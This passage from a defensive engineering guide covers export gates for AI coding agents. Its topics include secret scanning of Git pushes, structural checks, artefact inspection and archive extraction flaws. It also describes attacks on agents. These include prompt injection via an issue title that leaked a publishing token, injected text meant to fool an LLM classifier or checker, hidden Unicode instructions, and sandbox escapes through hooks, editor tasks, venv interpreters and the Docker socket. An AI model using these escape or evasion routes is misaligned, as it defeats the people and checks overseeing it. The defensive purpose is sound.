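| Withhold the "workflows" permission from the agent's token | The agent can't push changes to build instructions |
| Let cloud accounts accept only builds from `main` | A task branch can't obtain cloud credentials |

The read-only default and the withheld permission work best together, because an agent that can edit the build instructions can also use them to request a more powerful token.

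GitHub doesn't normally start another build when a build pushes with its own `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If a broker pushes with a GitHub App or user token instead, the push starts builds as a developer's would.

Agents that run inside builds need stricter limits, because outsiders may be able to start them. In February 2026, attackers put instructions in the title of an issue (a bug report or request) for Cline, another coding agent. According to The Hacker News (2026), an agent that sorted Cline's issues followed the instructions, and the attackers obtained a publishing token and released an unauthorised version of Cline without needing permission to push anything.

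Checking who started the build isn't enough. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of Anthropic's action didn't check whether the account belonged to a person or another program. An attacker with permission to edit issues could also wait for a trusted user's issue to start the build, then change its text before the agent read it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race on text instead of a file. The Hacker News advises updating to version 1.0.94 or later and giving builds that process untrusted text no secrets except the Anthropic key and `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

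Release builds often don't need a stored publishing token. *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) covers trusted publishing, in which a package registry accepts a short-lived identity from one named build. The registry should also require that build to run in the protected release environment. Otherwise, an agent that can change the build on its own branch might still be able to publish.

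## Scanning commits and diffs before a push

The push procedure in the previous section blocks any commit that the export gate rejects. The gate searches the outgoing commits for secrets and for changes that could harm whoever downloads or builds them. To do this reliably, it has to read exactly what Git will send.

### A clean diff with a secret in its history

As the previous section explained, a push sends every commit that the server lacks, including any secret that a later commit deleted.

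Suppose the server's `main` branch is at commit `4be07d2`, and Ana's agent makes two commits on top of it. The first, `71c0e95`, adds a payment test with a real API key in the code. The second, `9f3c2a1`, replaces the key with a value that the test reads from an environment variable. The agent then asks to push `9f3c2a1`.

| What the gate scans | Does it contain the key? |
|---|---|
| The files in the workspace | No |
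| The diff from `4be07d2` to `9f3c2a1` | No |
| The diff from `4be07d2` to `71c0e95` | Yes |
| The objects that the push sends | Yes |

Anyone who can read the server's repository can check out `71c0e95` and copy the key. Combining the commits when Ana merges the branch doesn't help, because the server already has both.

The workspace can differ from what Git pushes in other ways too. If the agent stages a file and then edits it on disk, Git commits the staged version. A background script can also change a file after the scan. A workspace scan also flags files such as `.env` that Git ignores and won't push.

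### Listing what Git will send

The broker has already imported the commit into its own repository, so it can list the new objects there:

```
git --no-replace-objects rev-list --objects --no-object-names 9f3c2a1 ^4be07d2
```

With full hashes in place of the short ones, this command lists every object reachable from the first commit but not from the second. These objects are commits, trees (Git's records of directories) and blobs (file contents). The gate can then read each one with `git cat-file`, which by default returns the stored content without converting it.

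The commit after the caret must be one the server really has. The push procedure records two such commits, `base` and `old`. The agent's own repository also records the server's branches, but the agent can edit that record. If the gate used it and the agent had set it to `9f3c2a1`, the list would be empty and the scan would find nothing.

The gate should also avoid `--missing=allow-any` and `--filter`, which can make the list incomplete. Git normally stops with an error if an object is missing, but `--missing=allow-any` silently omits it, and `--filter` can omit large files. The gate needs `--no-replace-objects`, because Git can otherwise show a replacement for an object while a push still sends the original.

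The list is enough for a search of file contents, but not for checks on names or file types. Git describes the path names that `rev-list` can print as mostly a hint for its own packing. If the same contents appear under two names, it prints only one. Making `build.sh` executable, or moving a harmless text file into the folder for build instructions, doesn't create a new blob at all. The gate therefore has to compare directories as well, once for each new commit:

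```
git --no-replace-objects diff-tree --root -r -m -z --no-renames 71c0e95
```

For each changed entry, this prints the old and new modes and hashes, and the path. `-r` includes subdirectories, and `-z` separates entries with NUL bytes, which file names can't contain. `-m` compares a merge commit with each of its parents. Without it, Git doesn't show differences for merge commits when it reads a list of commits, so a change made during a merge would go unchecked.

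### Tying the result to a commit

A commit's hash depends on the hashes of its directory tree and its parents, and the tree's hash depends on every file in it. If the agent changes one character anywhere in the history, the commit gets a different hash. An approval that names the full hash therefore can't cover different files.

```
scan(repository, commit, known, text):
    objects = objects that commit needs and the commits in known don't have
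    refuse if an object is missing or too large to scan
    search every object for secrets
    for each new commit, compared with each of its parents:
        apply the structural checks to every changed entry
    check the whole tree of each new commit for colliding names
    search text for secrets and hidden characters
    record repository, commit, known, a hash of text, and the rule version
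```

Here `known` contains `base` and, after the first push, `old`. The broker then pushes the recorded hash, so it doesn't push any commit the agent adds during the scan. The rule version lets the broker repeat the scan if someone updates the rules before the push.

A team could run such a scan in two Git hooks. The `pre-push` hook runs on the developer's machine and receives the local and remote hashes for each branch, but `--no-verify` skips it. The `pre-receive` hook runs on the server and can refuse the whole push. The agent can't skip this hook, so it's a good second check on a self-hosted server, but it can't replace the gate in the broker because the secret has already reached the server when the hook runs.

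### Checks on the structure of a change

A commit can be dangerous even if it contains no secrets. The gate can recognise symbolic links, submodules and executable files by the modes Git records, without opening them.

| Change | How the gate recognises it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New or changed symbolic link | Mode 120000 | Refuse if the target is absolute, outside the repository or in `.git` |
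| New or changed submodule | Mode 160000, or an edit to `.gitmodules` | Refuse unless the user has approved the address and commit |
| Newly executable file | Mode 100755 where it was absent before | Show it to the reviewer |
| Unsafe path name | "..", `.git`, control characters or endings that Windows strips | Refuse |
| Colliding path names | Names that match after ignoring case and normalising Unicode | Refuse |
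| Binary file | Contents that aren't valid text | Refuse unless the task needs it |
| Large file | Size above a fixed limit | Refuse, never skip |
| Hidden Unicode characters | Invisible or text-reversing characters | Refuse in code and agent instructions, otherwise ask |
| Build workflow | `.github/workflows`, `.gitlab-ci.yml` and the scripts they run | Require a person's approval |
| Agent or editor settings | `.claude`, `.cursor`, `.vscode`, `.mcp.json`, `AGENTS.md` | Require a person's approval |

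The gate can read a symbolic link's target from its blob without following the link. It should resolve the target against the directories in the commit, because the links on the broker's disk may differ. For example, a link at `docs/latest` whose target is `../../shared` leaves the repository, while `../src` doesn't. If a directory along the way is a link, the gate has to resolve that too. It should also recheck existing links when a commit changes a directory they pass through.

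For a submodule, the push contains only the hash of a commit in another repository, so there are no files to scan. A colleague who updates the submodule will download its files from the address in `.gitmodules`. The gate therefore has to check that address and confirm that the commit exists there. The submodule's own commits need a separate scan.

**Path names.** Git's consistency checker, `git fsck`, looks for many malformed names, but it reports some dangerous ones only as warnings, including entries named `..` or `.git` and paths that start with a slash. It reports an error for two entries with exactly the same name and for a `.gitmodules` file that is a symbolic link, but only an informational message for a `.gitattributes` file that is one. The gate therefore has to read the individual messages and apply its own rules for which ones block the push.

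The checker's rule on duplicate entries doesn't catch names that differ only in case, such as `Config` and `config`. On most Macs and Windows machines, checking one out can overwrite the other. If one is a link to a directory and the other is a real directory, a file that belongs in the real directory could end up at the link's target. The gate has to check the whole tree, because a new file can collide with an existing one.

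Some Unicode characters reverse the direction of the text after them, so a reviewer can see code in a different order from the one the compiler reads. Others are invisible on screen but still reach a model that reads the file, so they can be used to pass instructions to the next agent. These characters have ordinary uses in Arabic and Hebrew text and in some emoji, so refusing them everywhere would break translated files.

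Workflow and settings files are dangerous because other programs act on them. If an agent's settings file reaches `main`, it will affect the agent of everyone who clones the project. A fixed list of paths can't cover every dangerous file, because a workflow can run any script in the repository. A team can start with the known paths and add the scripts that its own builds call.

These checks apply to every new commit, because someone can check out any of them. If a later commit already fixes the problem, the broker can offer to combine the new commits into one that contains only the final files. The combined commit has a new hash and needs its own scan.

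### Attributes that hide a file from the diff

Besides assigning filters, the tracked `.gitattributes` file can change how a diff shows a file. An agent can edit it in the same commit as a file it is trying to hide. According to Git's documentation, a line such as `*.ps -diff` makes a diff show only "Binary files differ" for matching files, even if they contain plain text. Similarly, GitHub's website leaves files marked `linguist-generated` out of the displayed diff by default. Projects use this attribute to spare reviewers thousands of generated lines, but it also works on handwritten files.

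Other attributes make Git run a program. A file can have its own diff program, or a `textconv` program that converts content such as an image's metadata into text for display. As with filters, the Git configuration defines the command. A scan that relies on `git diff` would then read the program's output. If an attacker controlled the configuration, the scan would also run the attacker's program.

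Reading the blobs directly avoids all of this. `git diff-tree` in the form above doesn't produce a text diff, so it doesn't need to run either kind of program. If the broker also has to show Ana a readable diff, it can use `--text`, which treats every file as text, along with `--no-ext-diff` and `--no-textconv`, which prevent the programs from running. The gate should still flag a change to `.gitattributes` that hides files, because a colleague reviewing the work on GitHub will see GitHub's diff, not the broker's.

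The scan shouldn't check the files out to disk first. A `smudge` filter or a change of text encoding could alter them during checkout, and the scanner would then read something different from what the push sends.

With Git LFS, the stored blob is only a short pointer to a large file on a separate server. The LFS program uploads that file itself, usually from a `pre-push` hook. The broker has to scan the large file before uploading it, or an agent could mark any file for LFS and send it past the gate. Git also treats UTF-16 text as binary unless an attribute overrides this. A search for an ordinary key won't match in UTF-16 text because the encoding uses at least two bytes for every character, so the gate should decode the file before searching it.

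### Messages, branch names and pull requests

Commit objects contain the commit message and the author's name and email address, so a scanner that searches all new objects, not only files, also covers the message. An agent can easily put a secret in the message by accident, for example by quoting an error that includes a database address containing a password.

Scanning commits doesn't cover the branch name, which isn't stored in them. The broker in the previous section chooses the name itself, so it doesn't need to scan it. If a product lets the agent choose the name, the gate has to scan it too, because it appears in emails, build logs and web addresses.

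Pull-request titles, descriptions and comments reach the server through the hosting service's API, not through Git. Agents often paste test output into them. The broker should pass this text through the same gate, send exactly the text it scanned, and scan again after any later edit. It should also check image addresses in the text, because displaying an image sends a request to the server in its address, and the address can contain data. Allowing images only from the project's own repository is usually enough.

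### Three ways to recognise a secret

Many services give their keys a fixed format. An AWS access key identifier can start with `AKIA`, and a common type of GitHub token starts with `ghp_`. A pattern that requires the prefix, length and permitted characters raises few false alarms. GitHub's tokens also end in a checksum, so a scanner can reject a made-up token without contacting GitHub. But a scanner that relies on these patterns finds only the formats on its list, so it misses passwords that people chose themselves, which have no fixed format.

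The second method looks for strings that seem random. Shannon's entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the string made up of character *i*, and the sum covers each distinct character in the string. The result is in bits per character. In `password`, six letters appear once and "s" appears twice, so *H* is 6 × (1/8 × 3) + (2/8 × 2) = 2.75. A random string of 40 characters drawn from 64 possible ones typically has an entropy of about 4.8 bits per character.

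Hashes cause false alarms because they look random by design. A Git hash has 40 characters drawn from a set of 16, so its entropy is typically about 3.7 bits per character and can't exceed 4. A secret key written with the same 16 characters scores about the same, so no threshold can separate the two. If the team raises the threshold above 4, the scanner ignores Git hashes but also misses every key in that format. It will still flag the checksums in a JavaScript lock file, which draw on a set of 64 characters and can number in the thousands.

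The surrounding text often shows whether a string is a secret, since `commit = ` suggests a hash and `api_key = ` suggests a credential. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scanner that gives a language model each candidate string with a 200-character window of code around it. Source files can run to thousands of lines, so the short window limits how much text the model has to process. The model should run locally, because sending the string to someone else's server would expose a possible secret. The surrounding code may also contain text meant to make the model classify the key as an example, so the model's classification shouldn't override a match with a known format.

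Finally, the gate can test whether a credential works by making a harmless request to the service that issued it, such as looking up which account it belongs to. If the request succeeds, the secret is certainly real. Failure is weaker evidence, because the credential may work only from the company's network or belong to a service the scanner doesn't support. The gate must send the candidate only to the issuer's fixed address. If it used an address from the code next to the key, an attacker could make it send the key to a server they chose. The test also needs network access, so it has to run in the broker, not in the agent's sandbox.

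Content that the agent has encoded, encrypted, split up or reworded can escape all of these methods.

### How accurate the scanners are

Studies usually report a scanner's recall, the share of real secrets it finds, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are real.

For *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), Basak, Cox and colleagues ran nine scanners on the same repositories. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision at 75%, followed by Gitleaks at 46%. Gitleaks had the highest recall at 88%, but more than half of its alarms were false. TruffleHog was third in recall at 52%. Basak and colleagues traced many of the false alarms to overly general patterns and entropy calculations. All of these tools have changed since, so the figures are better evidence of the trade-off between precision and recall than of how any current version performs.

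Newer results need careful comparison because two studies can both use the CredData benchmark and still measure different things. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) calls CredData the only public benchmark for the task that its authors know of. The benchmark labels each candidate as a real credential, a false one or unknown. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) counts only the real credentials as secrets and scores the individual tokens or the exact stretch of text that the model marks, not the line of code. A scanner that finds the right line but marks only half of the key would score well by line and badly by exact text, though finding the line is enough for an export gate.

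A bigger problem is that real secrets are much rarer in ordinary pushes than in a benchmark. Suppose a team makes 10,000 pushes, 50 of which contain a secret. Its scanner has 90% recall and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean pushes.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes with a secret | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Clean pushes | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 alarms are real, a precision of about 18%. On a test set where 1,500 of 10,000 samples contained a secret, the same scanner would raise 1,350 true alarms and 170 false ones. Its precision would be 89% only because secrets are more common in that set. A team should therefore ask a vendor for the false-alarm rate on ordinary code, or measure it on a few thousand of its own past pushes.

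When only 18% of alarms are real, people soon learn to dismiss them. For half to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.45%. The gate can get closer to that rate if it refuses a push at once for a known credential format or a credential that works, but holds a push with only a random-looking string until a person has looked at it. It can also exempt known checksums in lock files, but only after confirming that each one is in the right field and has the right form, because exempting the whole file would let someone hide a key there.

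The five missed secrets are a reason to keep credentials away from the agent in the first place.

### GitHub's push protection

GitHub's push protection blocks a push containing a recognised secret before it reaches the repository, whereas ordinary secret scanning raises an alert afterwards (*About push protection*). GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) said that the feature blocked only types of secret with low false-alarm rates. Given the arithmetic above, that limit is sensible for a service that interrupts so many developers, but it means other controls have to catch passwords and less common keys.

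When GitHub blocks a push from the command line, it shows up to five of the secrets it found. The developer can remove them or follow a link to the options for allowing the push. GitHub's documentation also lists two cases in which a secret gets through:

- If the repository already has an alert for the same secret, GitHub doesn't block it again.
- If the scan takes too long, GitHub accepts the push and scans the commits afterwards.

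Letting developers bypass a block by following a link and letting a push through when the scan times out are both reasonable when the aim is to help developers avoid mistakes. The timeout matters more for an agent, because an agent can produce a very large push without meaning any harm. The broker's gate should refuse a push when its own scan times out. The agent's account also shouldn't be able to bypass a block, because an injected instruction could tell the agent to follow the link.

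### The separate checking job in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents in GitHub's automated builds. It turns a user's plain-language description of a task into a build workflow. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) presents the system's security design as a combination of isolation, limited outputs and logging.

The agent never writes to the repository directly. The work goes through three jobs:

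1. The agent's job can read the repository but not change it. It saves its proposed changes as a patch, along with the text of any issue, comment or pull request it wants to create.
2. A detection job examines what the agent saved.
3. If the detection job finds nothing, other jobs with permission to write create the pull request or comment.

GitHub says this separation prevents even a fully compromised agent from directly changing the repository. It also says the write jobs make only the kinds of change that the workflow's author declared, so a workflow that declares only comments can't open a pull request.

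By default, the detection job uses a language model. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model receives the workflow's instructions, the proposed text and the patch, and reports whether it found a prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious change. If it reports any of them, the workflow fails and nothing is published. The workflow also fails if the detection job itself breaks down, which is the correct behavior for an export gate.

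The weak point is that the checking model is normally the same one that did the work, and it reads text that the agent wrote, so a malicious instruction that worked on the agent may also work on the checker. A pattern-based scanner doesn't have this problem. Users can add one as an extra step, or turn the model off and use only their own tools. For secrets, it is probably best to run both the model and a scanner.

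Teams should be careful when copying the examples on that page. In a version from April 2026, one example uses the Llama Guard model to classify the agent's output, and treats the output as safe if the model's reply contains the word "safe". The reply is either "safe" or "unsafe", and both contain "safe", so the check always passes. This is the same kind of mistake as comparing paths by their first few characters, and comparing the whole word fixes it. Another example loads a secret scanner from its developers' `main` branch, whose code can change between runs. Specifying an exact commit prevents that.

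The page also suggests shortening a large patch if the analysis takes too long. That is safe only if the write job publishes the shortened patch, because otherwise it publishes unchecked text. The page's alternative, setting a maximum patch size, avoids this problem.

### After the gate finds a secret

The gate first blocks the whole push. Its message to the agent should identify the commit, the file and the rule that matched but leave out the secret, because the message goes into the model's context and probably into a log. If the agent tries again to push the same secret in another form, the broker should stop the task and tell the user.

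Next, someone has to remove the secret from the commits. Deleting it in a new commit leaves it in the old one, as Ana's payment test showed. If nobody has pushed the work, the easiest repair is a single new commit on top of `4be07d2` with the corrected files. The broker scans and pushes that commit, and `71c0e95` stays on Ana's machine.

Once a secret has reached the server, removing it from the history takes longer and achieves less, because everyone with a copy of the branch has to replace that copy and the hosting service may keep the old commits available through a pull request. The owner should therefore deal with the credential before cleaning the history. GitHub says that anyone who has exposed a real secret must revoke it, and suggests considering a replacement first so that programs which depend on it keep working. That order makes sense in a private repository, but in a public one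 strangers may already be searching new commits for keys, and a short interruption is usually less harmful than leaving the old credential active. In both cases, the owner should check the issuing service's records for use of the old credential.

Ana should replace the payment key even though the gate stopped the push. The agent had the key in its context, so a copy may exist in the session's log or with the company that runs the model. The agent may also have sent the key out by another route before it tried to push.

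If the alarm was false, Ana can record an exception for that exact string in that file. The exception has to be stored where the agent can't write. Some scanners skip any line with a special comment, or read their exceptions from a file in the repository. The gate should ignore both, because an agent could use either to approve a secret in its own commit.

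## Checking generated files and packages before they are used elsewhere

Many of the files that leave a project never appear in a commit. When Ana releases a new version of her library, a build compiles the source, packs the result and uploads it to a package registry. A build may also upload its logs and test reports so that colleagues can see why it failed. These artefacts can contain a secret even if no commit does, because the build adds its own files and text.

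### What artefacts carry

| Artefact | How a credential gets in | How private source or local paths get in |
|---|---|---|
| Package | The packed folder contains a settings file with a registry token | The folder also contains tests, notes or uncompiled source |
| Archive of the whole project | It includes `.env`, or a token in `.git/config` | It includes every earlier commit, in `.git` |
| Container image | A build step copies in a key and a later step deletes it | A build step copies in the source to compile it |
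| Source map | The original code contains a key | The map holds the original code and its file paths |
| Log | A program prints its environment or a request header | Error messages show file paths |
| Test report | A failed comparison prints the values it compared | Coverage pages reproduce the code |
| Cache | A tool saves a login or a server's reply | A tool saves compiled copies of private modules |

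A container image is a stack of layers, and each layer is an archive of the files that one build step added or changed. If one step adds a secret key and a later step deletes it, the deletion only adds a marker that hides the key. Anyone who downloads the image can still open the earlier layer and read it. The export gate therefore has to scan every layer and the image's build history, which can include values passed to the build.

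Build services often replace known secrets in logs with asterisks. This works only when the secret appears in the form the service expects, so a secret printed in an encoded form gets past the filter.

An absolute path such as `/home/ana/project/src/pay.py` is less serious. It reveals a user name and a folder layout, which helps an attacker choose the target of an absolute symbolic link. Building in a neutral directory such as `/build` avoids most of these paths.

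### The source map in Claude Code's package

JavaScript build tools usually shorten the code and combine many files into one. A source map records how the result corresponds to the original files, so that a debugger can show readable code. Users don't need the source map to run the program.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, the public JavaScript package registry, with a source map included. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) gives the map's size as 59.8 MB. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) puts the exposed source at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials.

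The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026) quotes a more specific explanation from Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny: the release process had a few manual steps, and the team did one of them incorrectly.

Reports differ on how the source map exposed the code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) says that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, while Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* says that the map itself contained the full source. Both may be true, because a source map can embed the original files and also give their addresses. A gate should check for embedded files and for addresses, since withdrawing a package doesn't block access to files at a public storage address.

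InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) lists three simple precautions, which aren't equally reliable: an ignore rule for map files, a list of permitted files in `package.json`, and a trial packing before publication.

| Check | Would it have caught the map? |
|---|---|
| Review of the source diff | No, because the build generates the map |
| Scan for secrets | Probably not, since Anthropic says no credentials were exposed |
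| Ignore rule for `.map` files | Yes, if someone had thought to write it |
| `files` list in `package.json` | Only if it left out the map. An entry for a whole folder includes any map in that folder |
| Trial packing | Only if someone read the output |
| Automatic comparison of the packed files with a permitted list | Yes |

The automatic comparison is the best of these because it doesn't depend on a person's attention or a rule specific to source maps. Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had bypassed its normal release safeguards. If that's right, the safeguards either lacked such a comparison or had one that didn't work. Nolan also reports a similar exposure of Claude Code's source in February 2025, so the risk wasn't new to the company.

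Anthropic couldn't undo the release. Developers had copied the code to GitHub within hours, and The Star reports that Anthropic's takedown requests removed thousands of copies but also affected repositories it hadn't meant to target.

### Building, inspecting and releasing the same file

The broker should build a release from the commit that the export gate approved and someone reviewed, not from the agent's workspace. The workspace may contain files that Git ignores, or compiled files that the agent has edited without changing their source.

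```
release(commit, permitted):
    refuse if commit lacks approval from the gate or a reviewer
    build commit in a new sandbox, with
        dependencies fixed by version and hash
        no credentials
        no cache that the agent can write to
    artefact = the file that the build produced
    budget = limits on total size, number of files and depth
    inspect(artefact, permitted, budget)
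    record commit, a hash of artefact and the rule version
    upload artefact
    download it again, and raise an alarm if the hash differs

inspect(archive, permitted, budget):
    for each member of archive, without writing it to disk:
        refuse if its name is unsafe, repeated or not in permitted
        refuse if it is encrypted, a device or an unexpected link
        read its contents, and refuse if budget runs out
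        scan its contents
        if it is an archive:
            inspect(it, the permitted list for it, budget)

on any error: refuse
```

The build needs a sandbox because it runs the project's own scripts and often those of its dependencies. The build should have no publishing credential. The process that uploads the finished file can hold that credential and doesn't need to run any project code.

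For a small command-line tool, the list of permitted files might contain only `package.json`, `README.md` and `dist/cli.js`. If the build adds `dist/cli.js.map`, the gate refuses the package until a person removes the file or adds it to the list. The agent must not be able to edit the list. Some build tools put a hash in each file name, so the list may need a pattern, but one as broad as `dist/*` would also permit `dist/cli.js.map`.

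A file with a permitted name can still have forbidden contents. A build tool can append a whole source map to `cli.js` as encoded text, or bundle a private module into the same file. The gate should therefore search for embedded source maps and check each file against an expected size. The secret-detection methods described for commits also apply here, once the gate has decoded and decompressed the contents.

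**Limits on unpacking.** The usual ZIP compression can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10 MB archive can expand to 10 GB, and an archive inside it can expand again. The gate should count the bytes it unpacks, because an attacker can falsify the sizes recorded in the archive. A single limit has to cover all the nested archives together, since a thousand small archives with separate limits could still fill the disk. When the gate reaches a limit, it should refuse the whole artefact, because an attacker could hide a file in any part it skipped.

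If a developer inspects a package and then runs `npm publish` in the project folder, npm packs the folder again, and the second package may differ from the first. The developer should instead pass npm the package file that was inspected. For a container image, the developer should record the image's digest, a hash that identifies its contents, and have colleagues download by digest, because a tag such as `latest` can later point to a different image.

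Logs and test reports have no fixed contents to compare against. The broker can often send only the test names, results and times instead of the full report. If someone needs the complete log, the broker can scan it and store it where only the team can read it, with an early deletion date.

### What signed provenance proves

Build provenance is a record of how a build service made a file. It normally contains the file's hash, the repository and commit, and the build instructions. The service signs the record, so nobody can change it without invalidating the signature. Before installing a package, a user can calculate its hash, check the signature, and confirm that the repository and build instructions are the expected ones. The last check is essential because an attacker can obtain valid provenance for a package built from their own repository.

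| Question | Does valid provenance answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this the file that the build produced? | Yes, through the hash |
| Which commit and instructions did the build use? | Yes, if the build service is honest and secure |
| Did anyone review that commit? | No |
| Is every file in the package meant to be there? | No |
| Are the dependencies safe? | No, although the record may list them |

Provenance is most useful against an attacker who replaces a package after the build or publishes one with a stolen token. It would not have caught the source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, because Anthropic had built that package itself.

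The signature is also trustworthy only if the build's own steps can't access the signing key. If a test script can use the key, an agent that edits the script can sign a false record. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, requires this separation at its third build level. To check the build service itself, a team can build the same commit on an independent machine and compare the hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning it produces an identical file each time. Many builds aren't reproducible because they include the current time in their output.

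### Archives that write outside their folder

An archive contains a series of named members. A program that unpacks it joins each name to a destination folder and creates a file at the resulting path. Whoever made the archive chose the names, so the program is exposed to the same path traversal problem as a broker handling an agent's request.

| Member | What an unsafe program does |
|---|---|
| A name with ".." components | Writes above the destination |
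| An absolute name | Ignores the destination |
| A symbolic link, then a file whose name passes through it | Writes the file wherever the link leads |
| A hard link to an outside file, then a file with the same name as the link | Writes into the outside file, if the program doesn't replace the link first |

Links are the hardest case. Suppose a program unpacks an archive into `/tmp/check`, and the first member is a link called `docs` that points to `/srv/shared`. The next member is an ordinary file called `docs/config`. Neither name contains ".." or starts with a slash, so a program that checks all the names in advance finds nothing wrong. It creates the link, and when it writes `docs/config`, the kernel follows the link and writes to `/srv/shared/config`. The program has to check each member against the folder's current contents, including everything earlier members added.

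The gate avoids these problems by reading archive members without writing them to disk. A program that must unpack an archive can use a new, empty directory and the `create` operation described earlier, and refuse links unless it needs them.

A scanner and an installer can read the same archive differently. A ZIP file describes its members twice, once before each member and again in a directory at the end. If the two descriptions disagree, or if two members have the same name, the scanner may check one file while the installer uses another. The export check should reject both kinds of archive.

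### Python's extraction filters and their 2025 flaws

For many years, Python's `tarfile` module wrote a tar archive's members to whatever paths their names specified. Python 3.12 introduced extraction filters, which inspect each member before the module writes it, and the developers also added them to maintenance releases of older versions.

| Filter | What it does |
|---|---|
| `fully_trusted` | Accepts everything |
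| `tar` | Removes leading slashes, refuses members that would land outside the destination, and drops some risky permissions |
| `data` | Does the same, and refuses device files, absolute links and links that lead outside |

Python 3.14 uses `data` by default. In 3.12 and 3.13 the default is still `fully_trusted`, so a program has to request `data` explicitly.

In June 2025, Python's developers disclosed five flaws in these filters:

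| Flaw | What a crafted archive could do |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-4517 | Write a file outside the destination despite the `data` filter |
| CVE-2025-4138 and CVE-2025-4330 | Create links that lead outside, and change some file metadata |
| CVE-2024-12718 | Change the timestamps or permissions of files outside |
| CVE-2025-4435 | Have the module extract members that the filter had rejected, if the program set `errorlevel` to 0 |

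CVE-2025-4517 came from the same kind of mistake as the flaw in Cursor's Write tool, which fell back to the original path when it couldn't resolve it. The filter called Python's `realpath` to find where an archive member would be written, but by default `realpath` returns a partly resolved path when it meets an error. If nested links made the resolved path longer than the operating system allows, `realpath` left the rest unresolved, and the filter accepted a path that only appeared to stay inside the destination directory. The fix added a `realpath` mode that ignores missing files but raises every other error. The filter now also simplifies the text of a link's target before writing the link, so that a later member can't change what a ".." in it refers to.

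The fixes are in Python 3.9.23, 3.10.18, 3.11.13, 3.12.11 and 3.13.4. The 3.9 branch no longer receives security updates, so its users should move to a supported version. Refusing every link member would have blocked the four flaws that depend on links, but not CVE-2025-4435, which involves how the module handles a refused member.

Even a correct extraction filter doesn't limit how much data an archive expands to. It also checks members one at a time, so if it rejects one partway through, the files already extracted stay on disk. The program should delete the whole destination directory when extraction fails.

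### Files that run outside the sandbox without leaving the workspace

Code can escape the sandbox without being uploaded. Editors and their extensions run on the host, the developer's machine outside the sandbox, and constantly read project files. If one of them runs a program it finds in the workspace, an agent can run code on the host just by writing a file.

This is the common thread in the series that Pillar published in July 2026, which includes the Docker, Seatbelt and Git findings described earlier. Cohen and colleagues spent several months testing Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They asked what each agent could run and what it could write, then looked for programs outside the sandbox that trusted those files. They group their seven findings into four failure modes:

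| Failure mode | Findings |
|---|---|
| A policy that blocks only the dangers on a list | Antigravity's Seatbelt policy |
| Project settings that work as code | Cursor's virtual environments, hooks and Git directories, and Antigravity's editor tasks |
| A command judged safe by its name | The Git command in Codex |
| A powerful local service within the agent's reach | The Docker socket in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI |

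The series shows that these escapes work, but not how common they are, because Pillar doesn't report how many attempts failed. Pillar sells a product that monitors such handovers, but most of the findings led to a fix, which is good independent evidence that they were real.

A Python virtual environment is a folder with its own Python interpreter and packages. Cursor comes with an extension that looks for these folders and runs each interpreter to learn its version. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3*, reports that the extension ran these interpreters outside the sandbox, although the sandboxed agent could replace them with its own programs.

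The extension recognised a Python environment by the files in it, so forbidding writes to `.venv`, the usual folder name, wouldn't have helped. In Lisichkin's tests, it also ran programs from folders called `data_cache` and `build_output`. He suggests turning off the automatic search or stopping the agent from creating the files that identify an environment. The second would interfere with ordinary Python work, since setting up an environment is often the agent's first step.

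Cursor's advisory is GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) describes the same flaw and lists 3.1.2 as the fixed version. Cursor fixed several of the other flaws in 3.0, so users still on that version are exposed to this one.

A hook is a command that runs at a set moment, such as the end of the agent's turn. To make it easier to use both products, Cursor could read hooks in Claude Code's format from `.claude/settings.local.json`. Cursor let its agent write to that file, then ran the commands in it without asking the user. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), the flaw has a severity of 8.5 out of 10, and version 3.0.0 fixes it.

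Cohen and colleagues recommend that such a hook require a separate approval, which shows the command and the file it came from. Their stronger suggestion is to run hooks under the same sandbox and rules as the agent's other commands. A product that supports another product's settings has to give them the same protections as its own.

Antigravity is based on VS Code, which can run a project's tasks automatically when the user opens the folder. Antigravity blocked its agent from writing several sensitive files in `.vscode`, but Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7*, found that it did not block the file that defines tasks. The agent could add a task that the editor would run on the host the next time the user opened the project, even in Secure Mode.

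As it did with the report on its Seatbelt policy, Google lowered the flaw's severity and, according to The Next Web, didn't patch it. Until Google names a fixed version, Antigravity users should check `.vscode` for changes before reopening a project where the agent has read untrusted material.

Adding the missing file to the list would stop this attack, but Lisichkin argues that no list of permitted or forbidden writes can solve the problem while the editor trusts what the agent writes. He is right that the problem is better fixed in the editor. A list is still useful until then, because a broker's developers can change their own list today but may have no control over the editor.

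The best repair depends on what the host program does. An approval prompt suits a hook or a task, because the user can recognise a command that belongs to the project. The search for Python interpreters should run in a sandbox instead, because it happens in the background and few people could answer a prompt about it.

### Renewing trust when the contents change

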